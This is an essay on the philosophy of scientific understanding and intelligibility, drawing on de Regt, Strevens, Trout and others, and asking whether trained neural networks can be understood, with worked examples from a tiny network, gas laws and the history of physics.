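# Intelligibility and Understandability of Scientific Models, and Whether Neural Networks Can Have Them

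## What it means to understand a model, and why neural networks raise the question

Philosophers of science call a theory or model intelligible when its users can see what follows from it and work with it. Machine learning researchers use "intelligible", and more often "understandable" or "interpretable", for computer models whose workings a person can follow. Neural networks have made both groups think harder about these words. A neural network is a model made of many simple connected units, and an automatic training procedure, rather than a scientist, sets how strongly each unit acts on the next. People who can inspect every number in a network often cannot say how it does what it does.

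In *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, Gao and Ganguli (2015) ask how neuroscientists would come to understand a brain circuit if they could one day measure every connection in it, the activity of every cell and every change that learning brings about. Researchers already have this kind of access to artificial networks. They know the full wiring, the behaviour of each unit, the rule that changed the connections and every example used in training, and they can run virtually any experiment they like. Yet Gao and Ganguli write that "a meaningful understanding of how these networks work still eludes us".

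Gao and Ganguli took their standard of understanding from the physicist Richard Feynman, who held that we understand a physical theory if we can say something about the solutions of its equations without solving them. Physicists can say a good deal about how a fluid will flow without solving the equations of fluid motion on a computer each time. By that standard, someone who can predict a network's behaviour only by running the network does not understand it. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students learn to understand that code. Training then produces millions of numbers, and nobody they knew felt that they grasped how the trained network works. Feeling that one does or doesn't understand a network is weak evidence, and Feynman's test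 is better because it requires predictions that can turn out to be wrong.

### Theories, models and explanations

A scientific model usually stands for some selected part of the world, which philosophers call its target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives as examples the billiard-ball model of a gas and the scale model of a bridge. A theory is more general. Newton's mechanics has laws of motion at its heart, and a physicist gets a model out of it by applying those laws to one system. For a pendulum, this means choosing the force that acts and saying where the mass lies. The usual model treats the bob as a point and the string as massless, which is true of no real pendulum, and for small swings it gives the period

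T = 2π√(L/g),

where L is the length of the string and g the strength of gravity.

On the philosopher James Woodward's account, an explanation shows why something is the case by showing how it would have been different if the factors cited had been different. For example, the pendulum formula can explain why a pendulum clock runs slow. A longer pendulum takes longer to swing, and one four times as long takes twice the time. The formula does not include the mass of the bob, so a heavier bob would have made no difference.

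Understanding is something a person achieves, and philosophers classify it partly by the grammar of the sentences that report it. "I understand why the house burned down" reports explanatory understanding, and "I understand politics" reports objectual understanding, the grasp of a whole subject matter. Explanatory understanding is closely tied to truth. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*, someone who blames an arsonist for a fire that faulty wiring caused does not understand why the house burned down, even if the explanation is coherent. Objectual understanding is less closely tied to truth and comes in degrees. According to *Explicating objectual understanding*, a person understands a subject by means of a theory to the degree that she can use the theory, the theory fits the facts, and she is justified in relying on it. The theory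 may even classify things without explaining anything.

Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, suggest that people who want interpretable networks seek objectual understanding, because they ask several kinds of questions about a network and only some are "why" questions.

Neither kind is the same as the feeling of having understood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) points out that conspiracy theorists have plenty of that feeling. Such worries led Carl Hempel, whose work dominated the theory of explanation in the mid-twentieth century, to keep understanding out of it. Philosophers returned to the topic once Henk de Regt had separated the feeling of understanding from understanding itself.

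People discussing neural networks often confuse understanding a model, which means grasping how it works, with understanding with a model, which means using it to grasp its target. The philosopher John Greco calls the thing understood the object of understanding and the thing used to understand it the vehicle. When a visitor uses a map of Midtown Manhattan to understand the streets, the streets are the object and the map is the vehicle. If she studied the map's colours and typefaces instead, the map would be the object. A scientific model can also be either.

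The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a car's fuel gauge as another example of a vehicle. Drivers learn from the gauge how much fuel they have without knowing how it works, which suggests that people might not need to understand a vehicle to understand something else through it. But a fuel level is a simple thing to learn. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) observes that even if an oracle gave physicists perfect predictions, they would still ask why and how. Philosophers still dispute whether a model that nobody understands can help answer those questions.

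### A network small enough to read

Take a network with two inputs, a and b, and one output. Between them sit two "hidden" units, so called because they are neither input nor output. Each hidden unit multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the results, and puts zero in place of the sum if the sum is negative. The first unit has the weights 1 and −1, the second −1 and 1, and the output adds the two units with a weight of 1 each:

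h₁ = max(0, a − b)

h₂ = max(0, b − a)

output = h₁ + h₂

If a is 7 and b is 3, the first unit gives 4, the second gives 0, and the output is 4. If a is 3 and b is 7, the first unit gives 0, the second gives 4, and the output is again 4.

A reader who has only the six weights (1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1) and the rule for using them must work through the steps to find the output when a is 1,204 and b is 1,198. A reader who knows only that the output is the distance between a and b can see immediately that it is 6. The second reader can also see that the output is never negative and that it stays the same if the inputs are swapped or both raised by a thousand. These facts also follow from the weights, but the first reader has to discover them.

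The two descriptions pick out exactly the same function. Unlike the phrase, the weights also specify how this network gets its answer, with one unit for the case where a is larger and the other for the case where b is. Wetzel and colleagues call an account of the steps mechanistic and an account of the whole relation between input and output functional. The second reader has a functional interpretation but knows nothing about the mechanism.

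So far the network has no target. Let a and b be the temperatures on the two sides of a wall, and let the output be the rate at which heat passes through, in suitable units. A person may understand this network completely and still know nothing about how walls lose heat. To understand heat loss with it, she needs evidence that the flow is proportional to the temperature difference, and to know why it is, she needs some theory of heat.

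In this example the phrase came first. Anyone who wanted a distance could have written down the six weights. Training runs the other way. As the science magazine Nautilus describes it, engineers feed in data and adjust the connections until the network's output matches the known right output as closely as possible. Suppose five of the weights are already correct, but the weight from the first hidden unit to the output is 0.5 where it should be 1. For the inputs 7 and 3 the network then gives 0.5 × 4 = 2, and the right answer is 4. The training program takes the squared error, (2 − 4)² = 4, and calculates how fast it changes as the weight changes:

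2 × (2 − 4) × 4 = −16.

The minus sign means that increasing the weight would reduce the error, so the program raises the weight by a small fraction of 16. If the fraction is 0.01, the weight rises from 0.5 to 0.66 and the output from 2 to 2.64. Repeating the step moves the weight towards 1.

None of this involves the idea of distance. Training also doesn't have to produce the simple weights above. If we double the two weights going into the first unit and halve the one coming out, the outputs stay the same for every input. One trained network may therefore contain 2, −2 and 0.5 where another contains 1, −1 and 1, so we can learn almost nothing from a single weight on its own.

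A patient reader can recover the phrase from six weights. AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into categories as specific as Shih Tzu and Pomeranian, has over 60 million. Reading them at one per second would take nearly two years, and reading a billion would take more than thirty. The arithmetic at each unit is no harder than in the six-weight case. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, even adopt the axiom that machine-learned models differ from classical ones only in size. On their view, Newton's law of gravity, with its one adjustable constant, and a network with billions of weights are both just functions with numbers to fill in.

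This seems right as a statement about mathematics, but size matters a great deal to someone trying to understand the model. Newton's law is simple enough that a physicist can predict closed orbits from its form alone, whatever the value of the constant, and nobody can do anything comparable with a billion weights. Beisbart and Räz attribute the difficulty to the interactions among units, which are so complex that scientists cannot easily match the units' activity to features they recognise in the data. Each unit in the small network had a role that takes half a sentence to state, but the training procedure does not guarantee this for a large network. Crook and Kaestner add that even the designers are often unclear about how the system solves its problem, because an automated procedure produced its structure. Philosophers call this opacity. Lillicrap and Kording leave open the possibility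 that researchers will one day find a language for explaining how large networks work, at a level between the weights and a word like "distance".

### Rival definitions

The terminology in this area is muddled. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2020) tried to clarify the most common terms in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 works. The two-unit network illustrates what each of their definitions requires.

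| Word | Definition in Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | In the two-unit network |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability, or intelligibility | The model makes a person understand how it works, with no need to explain its internal structure | Knowing that the output is a distance is enough |
| Comprehensibility | The learning algorithm can represent what it has learned in a form people understand | Training would have to deliver the phrase, or a formula, in place of six weights |
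| Interpretability | The ability to explain, or to give the meaning, in terms a person understands | Someone has to be able to supply the phrase |
| Explainability | An interface between person and model that is accurate as well as comprehensible | The distance formula serves, since it matches the network on every input |
| Transparency | The model is understandable by itself | A reader has to manage with the weights alone |

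The scheme is not quite consistent. Elsewhere in the same section, interpretability is a passive trait of the model, another name for transparency. A network that people understand only after someone explains it would be interpretable by one definition and not by the other. The meaning of understandability also shifts, from grasping how the model works to grasping a single decision.

The definition of interpretability in the table closely follows that of Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*: "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". This definition covers both the reasons for one decision and the general patterns in a model. It relies on the notion of explanation, which Doshi-Velez and Kim admitted they could not formally define. They wanted something that experiments with people could make precise, so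 a loose starting point does little harm. The survey *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (2020) collects narrower proposals. One defines interpretability as the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision, and another as the degree to which a person can consistently predict the model's decisions. Even in the small network, a person can do one without the other. A reader who knows only the word "distance" can predict every output without knowing which unit produced it, while a reader who has traced the inputs 7 and 3 through the weights knows exactly what caused the 4 but may have to start again for the next pair.

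Researchers use "explainability" even less consistently. For Gambhir and colleagues, interpretability concerns a model's structure, and explainability concerns whether people can connect that structure to what they already know about the subject. The small network is interpretable as soon as someone sees how it computes a distance, but it becomes explainable only when a and b are temperatures and people can relate the computation to known physics. Their example of a model that is interpretable but not explainable is a formula for the density of dark matter haloes. Cosmologists know how each parameter changes the curve but not why haloes have that shape. Under these definitions, a model must be at least partly interpretable to be explainable. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues use the word for techniques that turn a *non-interpretable* model into an explainable one, so the two papers disagree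 about whether this standard case is possible.

"Intelligible" is also used inconsistently. *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI* (Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues, 2022) drew on a meeting of 18 experts from technical and social fields to settle a common vocabulary. It defines an intelligible system as an understandable one with inherent interpretability, which seems to rule out a network that makes sense only through later analysis. It also lists an earlier survey that distinguishes "understandable" from "intelligible", whereas Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat them as the same. In epistemology, Wayne Riggs has used "intelligibility" for a grasp of order and pattern that need not have much connection to truth.

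Practitioners haven't settled on one meaning of interpretability either. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 practitioners, 10 of whom took it to mean understanding the model itself, including its inner workings. In *GFGE* (2026), Zhong still found the terminology inconsistent.

Much of this dispute is about terminology, but two disagreements are substantive. The first is whether someone who can predict what a model will do, but knows nothing about how it works inside, understands it. The second is whether understandability is a property of the model alone or of the model together with its audience. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues include the audience in their definition of explainable AI, and Gambhir and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking of models by interpretability depends on who is interpreting them. The six weights, for example,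 are clear to an engineer but useless to a child who has not learned about negative numbers.

Here, intelligibility means the qualities of a theory or model that let particular users work with it and see its consequences. De Regt and Dennis Dieks have proposed a test close to Feynman's, in which a theory or model is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. Understandability means the degree to which a person can grasp how a model works, and interpretability is the general term for how far people can understand a model or its outputs. A transparent model is one that people can understand without added explanation. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton divided transparency into several kinds. "Explainability" has no settled meaning worth keeping, so it appears only where an author uses it.

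## Intelligibility as the ability to use a theory

De Haro and de Regt (2018) argue in *A Precipice Below Which Lies Absurdity?* that understanding takes skill as well as knowledge. A student who says that the greenhouse effect is warming the planet has named the right cause but may only have memorised it. In their view, he understands why the planet is warming only if he can apply what he knows and see what follows from it in particular cases. The philosopher Peter Lipton had held that understanding is just more knowledge, namely knowledge of causes.

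Their argument draws on the contextual theory of scientific understanding, which de Regt and Dieks (2003) set out in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*. De Regt and Dieks wanted an account that fit how scientists work and covered the very different things scientists have meant by understanding. Lord Kelvin, for example, thought he understood a subject in physics if he could make a mechanical model of it, but quantum physicists have had to do without such models. De Regt developed the theory further in his 2017 book *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, which contains a definition of intelligibility and two criteria.

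### The definition and the criteria

De Regt defines intelligibility as the value scientists place on the qualities of a theory that make it easier to use. These qualities may include simplicity, scope, familiarity, and how easily people can visualise what the theory describes. According to the review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, using a theory here means exercising the judgement and skill needed to build explanatory models with it.

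The criterion for understanding phenomena, or CUP, connects the theory to the world:

CUP: Scientists understand a phenomenon P if and only if they have an explanation of P that rests on an intelligible theory T, fits the observations and does not contradict itself.

The theory is the vehicle of understanding and the phenomenon is its object, and scientists have to understand the theory before they can understand the phenomenon through it. Luo (2024) reports in *Understanding and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* that de Regt considers an explanation to be a systematic line of reasoning that connects the phenomenon with things people already accept. It may cite causes but doesn't have to. De Regt treats consistency and fit with observation as values, because scientists can differ over how to rank and apply them, though every scientific explanation must meet both to some degree. He doesn't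 include truth among them, because scientists often explain things with models they know to be false in some respect, such as a pendulum with a massless string.

The second criterion is a test for whether a theory is intelligible:

CIT₁: A theory T is intelligible to scientists in a context C if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation.

Scientists recognise a consequence qualitatively when they see what kind of thing will happen, or which way a quantity will change, without knowing by how much. The consequences must be characteristic of the theory, which presumably excludes those anyone would expect even without it. Scientists may use sketches, analogies and rough estimates. They need only recognise the consequences in one form of the theory, so a theory can be intelligible if physicists see its consequences in diagrams but not in its equations.

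The context C includes the scientists' skills and background knowledge, which differ between periods and disciplines. *Technological Understanding* (2025) concludes from this that nobody can assess a theory's intelligibility apart from the people who use it, and that scientific understanding also depends on the context, because it requires an intelligible theory.

CIT₁ is stated with an "if", so it gives only a sufficient condition. A theory is intelligible to scientists who pass the test, but it may also be intelligible in some other way to scientists who fail it. CIT₁ alone therefore cannot show that a theory or model is unintelligible. De Regt added the subscript because he expects there to be other tests, although his book offers none. Mazviita Chirimuuta, who has used the criterion against trained networks, so needs a further premise, for example that no other test suits the case.

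### Heating a closed vessel

Suppose a sealed, rigid vessel of air is heated on a stove. The kinetic theory of gases describes the air as a huge number of tiny molecules that fly about and bounce off the walls. Each bounce pushes on the wall, and the pressure is the total push on each unit of area. Heat makes the molecules move faster on average, so they hit the walls harder and, because they cross the vessel sooner, more often. No molecules can escape and the vessel can't expand, so nothing offsets these two effects, and the pressure must rise.

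This reasoning needed no numbers, and we can use the same picture to answer other questions. If we pump in more air, more molecules hit the walls and the pressure rises. If we push in a piston, the molecules have a shorter distance to travel between hits, so the pressure also rises.

The ideal gas law relates the same quantities exactly:

PV = NkT

P is the pressure, V the volume, N the number of molecules, T the temperature measured from absolute zero, and k a fixed number called Boltzmann's constant. If we heat the vessel from 300 to 360 kelvin (about 27 to 87 °C), N and V stay the same, so the pressure rises by a factor of 360/300 = 1.2.

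The picture alone does not tell us that the pressure rises by a fifth, but it does provide more than a direction. Suppose every molecule doubles its speed. Each hit then delivers twice the push and the hits come twice as often, so the pressure is four times as great. In other words, pressure varies with the square of the speed. According to *History and outlook of statistical physics*, Daniel Bernoulli reached this result in 1738 from a "billiard ball" model of a gas. The exact version, as the University of Central Florida's *Chapter 13 Temperature, Kinetic Theory, and the Gas Laws* gives it, is

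PV = ⅓Nmv²,

where m is the mass of one molecule and v² the average of the squared speeds. Setting the right-hand sides of the two equations equal gives kT = ⅓mv², so the temperature of the gas is a measure of how energetically its molecules move. To raise the pressure by a fifth, the molecules have to speed up by only about a tenth, since √1.2 is roughly 1.095.

A chemistry textbook, BCcampus' *Chapter 6. Gases*, offers students two ways to predict what heating will do to a gas. They can think of the molecules, or rearrange the gas law and notice that the temperature is in the numerator. The second method also involves no exact calculation, so a student who only reads the direction off the formula passes CIT₁ on this question as well. But a student who thinks of the molecules can also say why the pressure rises, and can guess that the law will fail in a gas so dense that the molecules nearly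 touch, because their size and their attraction to one another will then matter. The formula alone gives no reason to expect this failure. CIT₁ will distinguish the two students only if the examiner asks a wide enough range of questions.

### Why explaining takes judgement

De Regt's argument for requiring intelligible theories starts from how scientists apply them. He follows Nancy Cartwright, Mary Morgan and Margaret Morrison, who stressed that scientists rarely derive a phenomenon directly from a theory and instead build a model that mediates between the two. De Haro and de Regt point out that quantum mechanics does not simply supply true statements about real hydrogen atoms. A physicist first has to construct a model of the atom, deciding what to leave out and what to approximate, and neither the theory nor the data determine these decisions.

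To choose simplifications well, a scientist needs some sense of how each one will affect the results. Someone who pictures a gas as flying molecules can see that treating them as points will barely change the results if the gas is thin. Calling the theory intelligible to her means that she has this kind of sense. Without it she cannot build models that explain the phenomenon, and she needs an explanation to understand it.

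De Haro and de Regt add that the skill is tacit, that scientists acquire it through education and practice, and that strict rules or algorithms cannot replace it. This last claim is the most doubtful part of the argument, since training algorithms now produce models that predict very well although nobody chose their simplifications. But de Regt's argument doesn't depend on it, because a physicist who gets a finished model from a machine still has to judge where it applies and what it ignores before she can explain anything with it.

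The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews questioned an earlier assumption, that correct explanations are among the aims of science. An empiricist could hold that explanations matter only because they help scientists predict what they will observe. The reviewer complained that De Regt does not make clear in his book how he avoids this view. If the empiricist is right, a network that predicted everything would give scientists all they want.

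Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) consider this possibility in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*. They imagine an oracle that always correctly predicts the outcome of a particle physics experiment, the products of a chemical reaction or the function of a protein. It would revolutionise science, but they are convinced that scientists would still want to grasp how the predictions come about and, in de Regt and Dieks's words, "to develop a feeling for the consequences in concrete situations".

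An empiricist could object that this only reports what scientists happen to want. Krenn and colleagues give a better argument. Suppose a computer search finds the best battery material yet for storing energy. The discovery would be very useful, but chemists would not have gained understanding unless they could apply the principles behind it in other contexts without computation. This matters in practice because knowing the principles helps people see which questions are worth asking, whereas with only an oracle they must think of each question and ask it separately.

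Krenn and colleagues surveyed dozens of scientists and collected cases in which computation led to understanding. In one, researchers calculating how ammonia crystallises under high pressure expected densely packed ammonia molecules (NH₃), but the computer found alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄. The researchers recognised this as spontaneous ionisation, in which molecules trade a hydrogen nucleus and become charged, a process familiar from acid-base chemistry. Scientists can now apply the idea to other matter under high pressure without running a simulation. AlphaFold, the network that predicts the shapes of proteins, had not led to any comparable understanding when Krenn and colleagues wrote in 2022. They classed it as an oracle, but said it might help people understand proteins in future.

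### Gravity at a distance

The Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens was among the most capable readers of Newton's theory of gravity. He accepted that a force weakening with the square of the distance keeps the planets in their orbits, but the idea that bodies attract each other across empty space seemed absurd to him. He had learned from Descartes's followers to explain nature by particles that push one another on contact, so he tried to explain gravity by the whirling of very fine matter.

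De Regt uses the case to show that standards of intelligibility change. Later physicists grew up with attraction at a distance and reasoned with it comfortably. De Haro and de Regt add that if Newton had kept strictly to Descartes's principles, which made only contact explanations intelligible, he would not have had the concepts to formulate his law of gravitation.

The philosopher Steffen Ducheyne draws nearly the opposite lesson, arguing that de Regt and Dieks ask too much when they make understanding depend on a match between scientists' skills and the virtues they value in theories. Huygens and Newton had different views of the world and of what counts as a proper explanation, but Ducheyne argues that scientists who differ in these ways can still understand each other's positions, both qualitatively and quantitatively. If he is right, Huygens understood Newton's theory but did not believe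 it.

A defender of De Regt's theory can accept this description of Huygens and reply that CIT₁ is about foreseeing consequences, which people can do with a theory they reject. If Huygens could see what Newton's principles implied for the planets, then by CIT₁ Newton's theory was intelligible to him. But then De Regt can no longer offer Huygens as someone to whom the theory was unintelligible, at least in the sense that CIT₁ tests. Huygens objected to the kind of cause Newton's theory invoked, and a test of use does not detect such objections. This is probably the right result, because a physicist's complaint that a theory is absurd is poor evidence that she cannot work with it.

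### Two versions of quantum mechanics

By contrast, physicists had trouble using Werner Heisenberg's matrix mechanics of 1925. The theory related quantities that experimenters could observe, such as the frequencies and intensities of the light that atoms emit, but it offered no picture of the atom. It also used matrices, arrays of numbers that most physicists of the time did not know how to handle. Even the spectrum of hydrogen, the simplest atom, was extremely complicated to explain with the theory.

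Erwin Schrödinger's wave mechanics described the atom in terms of waves, used more familiar equations, and yielded the hydrogen spectrum quite straightforwardly. He thought that people can understand only what they can picture in space and time, and that giving up such pictures would be "a complete surrender". Wolfgang Pauli replied that physicists would find matrix mechanics intelligible once they got used to it. In 1927 Heisenberg proposed that we understand a physical theory when we can think through its experimental consequences qualitatively in all simple cases and have checked that it never leads to contradictions. CIT₁ derives from this proposal.

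Neither side won outright, and students today learn a combination of the two theories. Schrödinger's picture works for a single electron, but the wave for two electrons exists in a mathematical space of six dimensions, and each further electron adds three more. Heisenberg brought visualisable notions back into his theory. Richard Feynman's diagrams later had a similar effect on quantum field theory. They do not depict physical processes, and physicists were at first unsure how to use them, but they became widely used over the following years because they made calculations much simpler.

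De Haro and de Regt conclude that visualisation is a common and valuable tool for understanding, but not a necessary one. The history supports this conclusion, and also the idea that an unintelligible theory slows scientists down, since physicists could get results much faster from wave mechanics than from matrix mechanics. Wave mechanics was both easier to picture and mathematically more familiar, so it is harder to say which quality made the difference.

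Luo doubts that de Regt's account of understanding fits quantum mechanics. Feynman said in 1967 that nobody really understands quantum mechanics, and many physicists still agree. Yet by de Regt's criteria, physicists have an intelligible theory and use it to explain many phenomena, so they understand both. Luo asks what physicists and philosophers are then still looking for when they debate interpretations of quantum mechanics, such as the many-worlds interpretation. De Regt replies that Feynman meant experts have trouble seeing how to understand the world if the theory is true, not that they fail to understand the theory itself.

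That is a plausible reading of Feynman, but accepting it means accepting part of Luo's view. People can be very good at seeing the consequences of a theory and still not understand what the world is like according to the theory, and CIT₁ does not test for whatever they lack.

### Whether a standard that varies can be a standard

*Scientific understanding across disciplines* (de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2026) argues that standards of intelligibility differ between communities, but whether particular scientists meet a standard is a matter of fact that others can check. So even if intelligibility depends on what scientists value, a community cannot make a theory intelligible just by declaring it so. An examiner can ask chemists which way a reaction will go and compare their answers with what the theory implies. This test does not rely on the chemists' feeling of having understood, so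 it also avoids the old objection that understanding is only a feeling, which de Regt had resisted in *The epistemic value of understanding* (2009).

De Regt accepts that his criteria can be used to evaluate a claim to understanding, but not to decide which theory scientists should adopt. He applies them to the eighteenth-century chemists who explained burning as the escape of a substance called phlogiston. These chemists could use their theory to reason about many processes. For example, they said that a candle in a closed vessel goes out because the air can absorb no more phlogiston. De Regt concludes that they had some understanding of combustion, and that it is difficult to say whether Lavoisier, whose oxygen theory replaced theirs, had more.

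Many readers will find that hard to accept, since phlogiston does not exist. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raised a related problem about "just-so stories", explanations made up to fit the facts. Such a story can be easy to follow, consistent and in agreement with the observations, yet it is hard to see why it should give anyone understanding. De Regt can answer that chemists used phlogiston theory to discover new things, including the gas we now call oxygen, and that just-so stories rarely lead to discoveries. But CUP as he states it does not require an explanation to lead to discoveries. The reply to the worry about norms works for intelligibility, which others can test, but less well for CUP as a whole.

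### From theories to single models

De Regt developed his criteria by studying physics, where scientists usually build models from a few fundamental theories. The 2026 paper, which he wrote with specialists in other fields, compares nine disciplines, and theories play a much smaller role in several of them.

The clearest case is neuroscience, which Ian Gold and Adina Roskies have described as poor in theories and rich in models. Neuroscientists often adapt mathematics that has nothing to do with brains. For example, they describe the brain as a "small-world" network, in which most connections are local but a few long ones keep the path between any two regions short. Several arrangements have this property, such as tight local clusters with a few long-range links or modules nested inside larger modules, and researchers have to interpret each one differently. They reason qualitatively, much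 as physicists do, but they have no fundamental theory of the brain to reason from. If CUP were correct as stated, they could not use these models to understand anything.

Daniel Kostić and Kareem Khalifa therefore proposed in 2025 to replace "theory" with "representation":

According to CIR, a scientific representation R is intelligible to scientists in a context C if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation.

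De Regt and colleagues suggest changing the criterion for phenomena to match:

CUP*: Scientists understand a phenomenon P if and only if they have an explanation of P that involves an intelligible representation R of P, fits the observations and does not contradict itself.

The change formalises what some researchers were already doing. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) had applied the qualitative test to models and suggested that good visualisation could help a model pass it. Astrophysicists apply a similar standard to simulations. When a black hole tears a star apart, telescopes sometimes detect more visible and ultraviolet light than astronomers can easily explain. In one simulation, a bubble of gas formed around the destroyed star, and its surface was the right temperature to emit this light. De Regt and colleagues hold that, however much exact calculation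 the computer does, astrophysicists understand the signal only when they themselves can trace how the model leads to it.

The revision still doesn't cover everything. Naturalists who study animals in the field seldom calculate, so it means little to ask whether they can do without it. De Regt and colleagues expect that biology will need several criteria. They also note that psychological theories mostly give how-possibly explanations, accounts of what could produce a behaviour, and that CUP would have to be broader to include them.

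This change matters a good deal for neural networks. Training does not derive a network from a theory of its target, so people could not use CIT₁ to ask about the network itself. With CIR, we can ask whether particular people, with the skills they have, can recognise characteristic consequences of a network without running it. Someone who knows that the two-unit network computes a distance can do so. Biologists would find a protein-folding network intelligible in this sense if they could tell, for instance, which changes to a protein would disrupt its predicted shape. Some experimenters have begun to test for this ability.

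However, CIR applies only to representations, so it doesn't apply to a network that represents nothing. The two-unit network represented nothing until its inputs stood for the temperatures on the two sides of a wall. CUP* also requires an explanation, so biologists could be very good at anticipating a network's predictions and still not understand why proteins fold as they do.

According to CIR, intelligibility depends on both a model and its users. CIR also implies that people can find a network intelligible without knowing how it works inside, as long as they can foresee what it will do. De Regt and Dieks may not fully accept this implication. When they contrasted understanding with having an oracle, they wanted scientists to grasp how the predictions are generated as well as to have a feeling for the consequences, and CIR tests only for the feeling for the consequences.

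## Understanding as grasp of a correct explanation

Chemists who believed in phlogiston could reason with their theory, and de Regt credits them with some understanding of combustion. The philosopher Michael Strevens (2013) disagrees in *No Understanding without Explanation*. He says historians of chemistry understand phlogiston theory, but the chemists who believed it did not understand combustion, because their explanation was wrong. On this view, understanding requires a correct explanation, and a theory that is easy to use at best helps people find one.

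### The feeling and the skill

Hempel considered understanding a psychological by-product of explanation. On his account, scientists explain an event by deducing it from laws of nature and the particular circumstances. For example, if someone heated a sealed vessel of gas from 300 to 360 kelvin, the gas law implies that the pressure rose by a fifth. Hempel accepted that such an argument helps us understand the event in one sense, because it shows that the event "was to be expected". Whether it shows this depends on logic and the facts, not on how anyone feels.

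J. D. Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argued that the feeling of having understood is not a sign that an explanation is true. Ptolemy, for instance, thought that once astronomers had shown the Earth to be at the centre of the universe, it was pointless to ask why heavy things fall towards it, and he was satisfied enough to stop looking for another explanation.

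Trout traces the feeling partly to two biases that psychologists have measured. One is hindsight bias. Before President Nixon's trip to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting with Mao. Afterwards they asked the same people to recall their estimates. Most remembered their estimates as more accurate than they had been, and after three to six months 84 percent showed the bias. Scientists also explain things after they know the outcome, so they can easily feel that it was bound to happen.

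The other bias is overconfidence. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people about the most frequent causes of death in the United States, and what odds they would give that their answers were right. Answers given at odds of 100 to 1 should have been right about 99 percent of the time, but only 73 percent were. Even at odds of 10,000 to 1 or more, at least a tenth of the answers were wrong.

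These experiments tested forecasts and factual answers rather than explanations. Trout extends the results to explanations because people explain things in hindsight, and because he sees no reason why answers to "why" questions should be exempt from overconfidence. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* gives more direct support, using experiments by the psychologist Frank Keil and his colleagues to argue that scientists, too, overestimate how deep and coherent their understanding is. However, Petri Ylikoski (2019), in a review of Khalifa's *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*, points out that the feeling of understanding signals when we need to learn more, even if it is badly calibrated.

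De Regt replies that understanding is a skill, not this feeling, which he leaves out of his theory. A chemist who can't say which way a reaction will go fails CIT₁, however sure she feels. When de Regt first criticised Trout's argument, in 2004, Trout answered that de Regt had misread him and that his argument was only against counterfeit understanding, not the genuine kind. De Regt returned to the dispute in *The epistemic value of understanding* (2009), where he argues that scientists cannot achieve the aims of science without skill in using theories, so philosophers cannot dismiss that skill along with the feeling.

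Trout and De Regt agree that the feeling of understanding proves nothing. But Trout holds that an accurate explanation, "no matter how nontransparent its components", is better than an inaccurate one that merely satisfies us. De Regt could not accept an explanation that nobody can use.

### Grasping an explanation

Strevens also thinks that a correct explanation is not enough if nobody grasps it. He calls his position the simple view:

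A person has scientific understanding of why something happens if and only if she grasps a correct scientific explanation of it.

Grasping an explanation takes more than knowing the statements in it. Suppose that Newton's theory is exactly true, and that a reliable teacher has told a student that Newton's laws imply Kepler's laws of planetary motion. The student knows every statement in the explanation and knows that the conclusion follows. According to Strevens, she still does not understand why the planets obey Kepler's laws if she can't see how the conclusion follows, or has little idea what Newton's second law means.

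In 2013 Strevens did not explain what grasping is. In *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, Strevens (2024) proposes that people grasp a property to the extent that they can recognise instances of it. His account therefore relies on an ability, as de Regt's does, but a more modest one.

Strevens has a separate term, "understanding with", for the ability to use a theory to explain things, or at least to follow such explanations. People can understand with a false theory, as historians of chemistry do. Understanding with is close to what de Regt calls intelligibility, but Strevens denies that understanding a phenomenon requires the skill to build explanations of it. Many people understand the tides, he says, but could never construct an explanation of them from the theory of gravity. The skill is still strong evidence of understanding. Insa Lawler, in *Understanding, explanation, and intelligibility*,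 similarly thinks that CIT₁ describes how intelligibility shows itself rather than what it requires.

The tides example is a good objection to the view that every individual must have this skill. It is a weaker objection to de Regt, who is mainly concerned with scientific communities, because people who understand the tides from a book rely on physicists who could build the explanation.

The philosopher Peter Lipton invented a harder case. In a boxing match, Malloy, the much better boxer, has agreed to go down in the tenth round, but Wilson knocks him out in the fifth with a lucky punch. A spectator who knows only about the deal has correctly predicted that Wilson would win. Lipton thought that this spectator understands why Wilson won, but Strevens replies that the spectator has the wrong explanation. The spectator does know something important, that Wilson would have won even without the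 punch. But he doesn't know what actually ended the fight, and because his prediction was correct, he has no reason to suspect that he is missing anything.

### Khalifa's account

In *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*, Kareem Khalifa defends the view that understanding is knowledge of explanations and adds that it comes in degrees. A person minimally understands why p if she believes that q explains why p and that belief is approximately true. To explain p, q must at least make a difference to p.

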